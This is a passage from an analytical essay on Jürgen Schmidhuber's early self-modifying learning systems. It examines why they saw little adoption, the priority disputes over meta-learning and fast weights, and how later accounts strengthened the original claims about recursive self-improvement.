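Poor results partly explain the low adoption, at least in recent years. Anyone who tried the plain 1994 system on the Southampton mazes would have switched to DRQN, but DRQN didn't appear until 2015. In the 1990s, the self-modifying learners beat variants of Q-learning on the group's own tasks, so weak scores can't explain why other researchers showed so little interest at the time.

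Kirsch writes that program search has had limited success because programs are made of discrete symbols, which leaves no gradient to follow, so the search has to try out alterations. This seems the most likely reason for the neglect of self-modifying policies. It doesn't apply to the 1993 network, which did use gradients but took a great deal of computation to train.

A simple shortage of compute is a less convincing explanation for the low adoption. In the difficult Southampton mazes, most runs without DRQN took 20 to 60 hours, while DRQN took 40 to 50 days. Kirsch and Schmidhuber do note that SSA is at a disadvantage on modern hardware, because it follows a single history of changes and so is hard to run across many processors. Missing details may also have discouraged adoption. The Southampton researchers complained that earlier papers had not given the exact implementation of the instructions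 some learners used to look for particular objects.

The field also rewarded other abilities. According to Peng, most new meta-learning methods between 2017 and 2019 were for few-shot image classification. Such benchmarks measure how accurate a network is after a handful of examples, not whether it has improved its own way of learning. Even the self-referential network of 2022 was evaluated on these tests, where it performed about as well as DeltaNet.

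Self-referential networks probably saw little use because researchers found an easier way to get the same benefit. Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed that when an outer algorithm trains the starting values, an ordinary network with enough memory can compute anything that a self-referential one can. Ordinary networks were also faster in the ProcGen experiments of Irie and colleagues, processing about 3,500 steps per second, compared with 1,700 for the self-referential one.

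Given all these other reasons, low adoption is poor evidence that the original results were wrong. But because few people have repeated the work, we know little about how reliable those results were. Low adoption also bears on the stronger claim of compounding gains. A learner whose ability to improve itself kept growing should have overtaken fixed methods in a long enough run, and people would have noticed before long even if the approach was unfashionable. The Southampton team gave the plain system 80 million steps, and it fell far behind. Those runs count against large compounding gains, at least with the original instructions in mazes like these. They don't rule out small improvements in how the learner changed itself, which could easily have been missed in average rewards.

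## Evidence from historical accounts: priority claims and their effect on assessments

Few researchers have run these programs, so most people know them only from histories, most of which Schmidhuber wrote himself. His accounts are usually good evidence of what he wrote and when, because readers can check the dates against the original documents. They are weaker evidence of how well his programs worked, because he has an interest in the programs being seen as successful. His most credible statements are the ones that go against that interest, such as his admission in his 1987 thesis that his results did not show self-reference.

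### What Schmidhuber claims

Schmidhuber has claimed his 1987 thesis as a starting point under two names, meta-learning and recursive self-improvement (RSI). In his 2017 slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he labelled the thesis "First concrete RSI". He contrasted his "concrete algorithms" with I. J. Good's "informal remarks" of 1965. On this reading, the label means that he was the first to specify a procedure, whether or not it worked.

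Three years later, Schmidhuber told much the same story as a history of meta-learning and mentioned RSI only in passing. He called the thesis "my first publication" on the subject, which is a modest claim. In February 2026, he updated *Deep Learning* (2019), another of his histories. Its reference list described the 2020 article as marking the anniversary of the "first publication on metalearning machines that learn to learn", without the word "my". He may only have been shortening a title, but the new wording can be read as a claim that his was the first such publication by anyone.

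Schmidhuber also used the older name in an abstract for a talk he had given at meta-learning workshops in 2020 and 2021, describing the self-modifying policies of 1994 as "meta-reinforcement learning". In March 2026 he published a post that relabelled the 2020 history as one of recursive self-improvement. In *Munich 1991*, an essay published that June, Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) used both names, listing "meta learning & recursive self-improvement (since 1987)" and citing the thesis and the 2020 history in support. In the July 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, traced "early work on concrete self-improvement algorithms" to the thesis.

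The choice of name seems to have depended more on the audience than on any new result. This isn't improper, because the two subjects overlap and the thesis fits both under a loose enough definition. But readers who take "recursive self-improvement" to mean compounding gains will think he is claiming much more than he did in the original papers.

### How the wording changed

The claims about results have also become stronger. These four pairs compare what Schmidhuber and his co-authors wrote at the time with how he or his co-authors later described the same work:

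| Work | Wording at the time | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 thesis | Results "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference" | "First concrete RSI" (2017) |
| 1993 network | Possible "in principle"; a "thought experiment" | Part of a line of research that "successfully demonstrated" such systems (2026) |
| 1994 system | "Encourages" a system to improve how it improves its learning | "Forces" policies to find better and better ways of modifying themselves (2020) |
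| Keys-and-doors experiment, 1997 | Solved "solely by self-modifications" | Solved "through recursive self-modifications only" (2017) |

The thesis abstract, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, begins with the claim that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning, so a learner needs many strategies suited to different contexts. The thesis did not start from the idea of an intelligence explosion.

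The case of the 1993 network is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because Schmidhuber already wrote in the abstract that the paper "constructively demonstrates" that networks could "in principle" run and improve their own learning algorithms. That wording is reasonable for a theoretical argument. In the survey, Ren and colleagues cite the 1993 network together with its 2022 successor, which Irie and colleagues did test. Their sentence is therefore defensible for the whole line of research, but it omits the fact that the 1993 paper contained no experiment.

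The change from "encourages" to "forces" is harder to defend, because the success-story algorithm can keep useless changes and so does not force self-modifications to get better. But the stronger claim dates from 2003, well before the recent interest in recursive self-improvement. Schmidhuber also qualified it later in the 2020 article, writing that the 1994 system relied on "growing statistical evidence" and was not guaranteed to make theoretically optimal changes.

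The slides report the same result for the keys-and-doors experiment as before, with only one word different. The new word, "recursive", implies that early changes made later ones better, which the experiment had not tested.

Apart from the 2022 network, Schmidhuber describes no later experiment in these accounts that would justify the stronger wording.

### Rival claims over meta-learning

The best-known rival claim concerns work by Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In a report of 1990 and a paper of 1991, Bengio and colleagues proposed learning the rule by which a network changes its connections. A simple rule of this kind is

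Δw = a·x·y − b·w,

where w is the strength of a connection, Δw is the change in it, and x and y are the activities of the units at its two ends. A designer would normally fix the numbers a and b in advance. Bengio and colleagues treated numbers like these as something to learn, so that a separate training procedure could search for a rule that made networks learn well.

Ren and colleagues credit this work in one sentence, writing that it made the optimiser itself "a learnable object". It came three years after the thesis and was narrower than Schmidhuber's proposal. The form of the rule was fixed in advance, and the rule could not alter the procedure that tuned it, so this was meta-learning without self-reference. These limits also made it much easier to test.

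In his Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio (2019) cited his own 1991 work for meta-learning. The disagreement soon became public, and Schmidhuber's reference list includes a 2019 Reddit discussion titled "NeurIPS 2019 Bengio Schmidhuber Meta-Learning Fiasco" (NeurIPS is a machine-learning conference). The dates favour Schmidhuber if any proposal for learning how to learn counts as meta-learning, but Bengio has a good case if the term covers only trainable learning rules for neural networks.

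Neither was the first to have a program adjust how it learns. In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolutionary searches that adapted their own mutation rates. Schmidhuber does not count these as "true" learning to learn. Ren and colleagues similarly exclude Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which improved through play, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed.

Eurisko is harder to exclude, because Lenat described it four years before Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis and it could revise the rules of thumb that guided its revisions. Schmidhuber faulted it for needing a person to assign credit, but his thesis had no convincing way to assign credit across a whole self-referential system either. By that standard, his 1994 system has a much better claim to be first than his thesis does.

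Other writers choose different starting points. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, begins its June 2026 history of the idea with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it, then moves on to Samuel and Good. It goes straight from Good to the Gödel machine of 2003, and credits Schmidhuber with giving the idea a formal expression in that design. Ren and colleagues also go back further than Good, to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, developed in the late 1940s, and John Myhill's formal treatment of 1964. They say this work clarified how a system could produce increasingly complex versions of itself.

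### Rival claims over fast weights

Fast weights are connection strengths that change while a network is running as well as during training, which is slower. The 1993 self-referential network uses fast weights, so the dispute includes which earlier work it derives from.

Christoph von der Malsburg, a neuroscientist, argued for rapidly changing connections in a 1981 report. In 1987 Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection two weights, a slow-changing one and a fast-changing one that soon decayed. Schmidhuber acknowledges von der Malsburg in the 2017 slides and the 2020 history, where he credits him as the first to explicitly emphasise the importance of such networks. He claims a narrower advance for himself. In his March 1991 report, he used gradient descent to train one network to control the fast weights of another.

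Schmidhuber's closest rivals for that advance are Knut Möller and Sebastian Thrun, who published a paper on "network modulation" in November 1990, four months before his report. In a footnote to the 1993 paper, Schmidhuber cited their work alongside his own as showing how one network may learn to make lasting changes to another's weights. He described the contexts as "quite different" and noted that neither approach was self-referential. But he did not compare the two methods, so the footnote doesn't show how much of his method they had anticipated. The passage on fast weights in his 2020 history names von der Malsburg but not Möller and Thrun.

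The 1993 paper cites neither von der Malsburg nor Hinton and Plaut. These omissions are weak evidence that Schmidhuber was withholding credit, because the paper's reference list has only eight entries and also leaves out his own 1987 thesis. None of the three earlier works described a network that could change all of its own weights, and none of the accounts discussed here mentions an earlier network that could, so his priority for that specific design looks secure.

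The fast-weight dispute has become heated mainly because of Transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In the June 2026 commentary *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier writes that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proved in a 2021 paper that one version of the 1991 system performs the same computation as linear attention. Linear attention is a simplified form of the mechanism that lets a Transformer combine information from different parts of a text. The proof does not show whether the designers of the 2017 Transformer knew of the 1991 work or drew on it.

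Neither answer would tell us much about recursive self-improvement. In the 1991 system, one network changes another and cannot change itself.

### Replies and independent comment

Schmidhuber has published long criticisms of Hinton's Honda Prize, the Turing Award that Hinton shared with Bengio and LeCun, and a 2022 paper by LeCun. Hinton answered the first on Reddit in 2020, writing that he would reply only once and that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in neural networks. In 2016, LeCun told *The New York Times* that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he did not deserve. Neither statement addresses the self-modifying learners, so we can't infer from them what Hinton or LeCun thought of those experiments.

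The June 2026 essay drew a wider range of comment. In its preface, David Ha of the company Sakana AI wrote that "virtually every core building block" of modern language models was published within a few months of 1991. Ha's endorsement is informed but not independent, because he and Schmidhuber wrote a well-known paper on world models together in 2018 and his company works on recursive self-improvement. akmaier nonetheless presents him as a working researcher with no interest in reopening old disputes over credit.

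akmaier accepts much of the ancestry that Schmidhuber describes and criticises researchers who fail to cite it. The commentary also insists that having an idea in a 1991 report is different from making it work at the scale and reliability people now depend on. For Transformers, akmaier rejects both the view that Schmidhuber simply invented them in 1991 and the view that his work was only a vague precursor. This is a sensible position, though it concerns the techniques in the 1991 timeline. akmaier mentions meta-learning and recursive self-improvement only as directions for the future and does not assess the early experiments.

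Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were more impatient when discussing the essay *Munich 1991*. One called Schmidhuber's reminders "beyond tiresome", but also said that he should have been recognised alongside Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Another argued that similar equations don't establish influence, and that Transformers would have appeared even without his papers. A third asked whether an abstract description of possible models is worth as much as a validated application trained on real data. A fourth considered his claim to LSTM, a recurrent network he developed with Sepp Hochreiter, "ironclad" and his claims about Transformers "far shakier", and thought that he undermined himself by conflating the two.

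### Have the claims affected how people judge the work?

The priority claims could distort assessments in either direction. Some readers might assume that whatever Schmidhuber proposed first also worked, while others might be so tired of the disputes that they dismiss the work without reading it.

There are a few documented cases of the first error. Peng's survey credits the 1987 thesis with an achievement that Schmidhuber disclaimed, and cybertronai credits the 1993 Amsterdam paper with an experiment it does not contain. Both mistakes present a proposal as a result. We don't know what caused them, and careless reading or a faulty summary could explain them just as well as Schmidhuber's statements about priority could.

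Schmidhuber's wording has certainly been reused, though the best-documented case is in a survey he co-wrote. In his 2020 history, he wrote that the logician Kurt Gödel constructed "formal statements that talk about the computation of other formal statements". The same phrase appears in the July 2026 survey, which has twelve authors and also cites another of his histories for its account of early neural networks. There is nothing wrong with reusing his own words, but a later researcher could not cite the survey as independent confirmation of the 2020 history.

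Schmidhuber's speaker biography from ICLR, which credits his group with establishing the field, may be another example. Speakers often supply their own biographies, so the conference's name adds little weight to the claim. Schmidhuber also licensed his 2020 history for reuse "including articles for Wikipedia and similar sites". The licence makes it easy for his account to spread but doesn't show that anyone has copied it.

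Other writers have used Schmidhuber's work without overstating it. In *Der Spiegel*, Schlak reported that Schmidhuber had researched RSI "for more than three decades", applying the modern label to work that mostly went by other names. But Schlak described the Gödel machine as a proposal and explained why it is extremely difficult to build. The Packt textbook passage *long short term memory networks* is also careful, stating that Schmidhuber "theorized" a mechanism in 1987 that "would be capable" of modifying its own learning algorithm. Yampolskiy also cited the 1990s programs without treating them as working RSI software.

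There is almost no evidence that the opposite error has harmed assessments of these learners, although there is plenty of irritation at the priority claims. *SchmidhubAI*, a satirical 2026 paper by Smith and Egger, describes a program that takes any AI paper and finds earlier work by Schmidhuber that anticipated it. The program gives each paper a "Schmidhuber Score", which it multiplies by between 1.3 and 1.8 to correct for his supposed under-appreciation. Eleven papers averaged 0.8970, and the satire itself scored 0.9500. Smith and Egger mock the habit of treating any resemblance as precedence, but they end by calling his contributions "genuine, profound, and wide-ranging".

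The Hacker News discussion is no better as evidence. Some commenters were impatient with Schmidhuber, but none of the top-level comments mentions meta-learning, self-modifying policies or SSA. We can't tell whether they had dismissed the experiments without reading about them or had never heard of them.

The timing also counts against irritation as the main reason for neglect. The disputes in Schmidhuber's own reference list date mostly from 2019 onwards, though it includes a 2011 letter to *Nature* about citations. By 2006 he was already writing that there had been little work on self-modifying learners outside his own laboratories. Earlier quarrels may have contributed, but the public disputes of the past decade cannot have caused neglect that came before them. They could still discourage people from running the missing controls now. Asking researchers to assess the 1994 report with and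 without its author's name could test this.

### Why a date cannot stand in for a result

According to akmaier, Schmidhuber has proposed that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and the person who popularises it should get credit only for popularising it. This rule is fair but leaves out the work of showing that the method does what its inventor hoped, which is the contribution in dispute for recursive self-improvement.

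The earliest dates and the best results belong to different pieces of work:

| Year | Work | What it added | What people had running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good's essay | The idea of machines that design better machines | Nothing |
| 1983 | Eurisko | Rules of thumb that revise other rules of thumb | The program, with Lenat pruning its output |
| 1987 | Schmidhuber's thesis | Learning strategies that apply to themselves | A simple language whose results did not show self-reference |
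| 1993 | Self-referential network | Access to all of a network's own weights | Nothing until the redesigned version of 2022 |
| 1994 | Incremental self-improvement | Self-generated changes with an automatic undo rule | Learners whose own changes raised their reward |

A historian needs dated documents and a definition of what counts as the invention to establish priority, and a single older document can overturn the claim. Evidence that a system improved its own ability to improve must come from runs of the program, with a suitable control and preferably a repetition by someone else, so an older document does not affect it.

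Whether Schmidhuber was the first to propose the 1994 system's design and whether the system demonstrated recursive self-improvement are separate questions. If someone discovered a 1980 thesis with the same design, he would lose his priority, but his learner would still have earned far more reward in the writing task than it did when it could not change its policy. If someone ran the missing fixed-modifier control and found that it did just as well as the self-modifying learner, his priority would stand, but the case for recursive improvement in that task would be much weaker.
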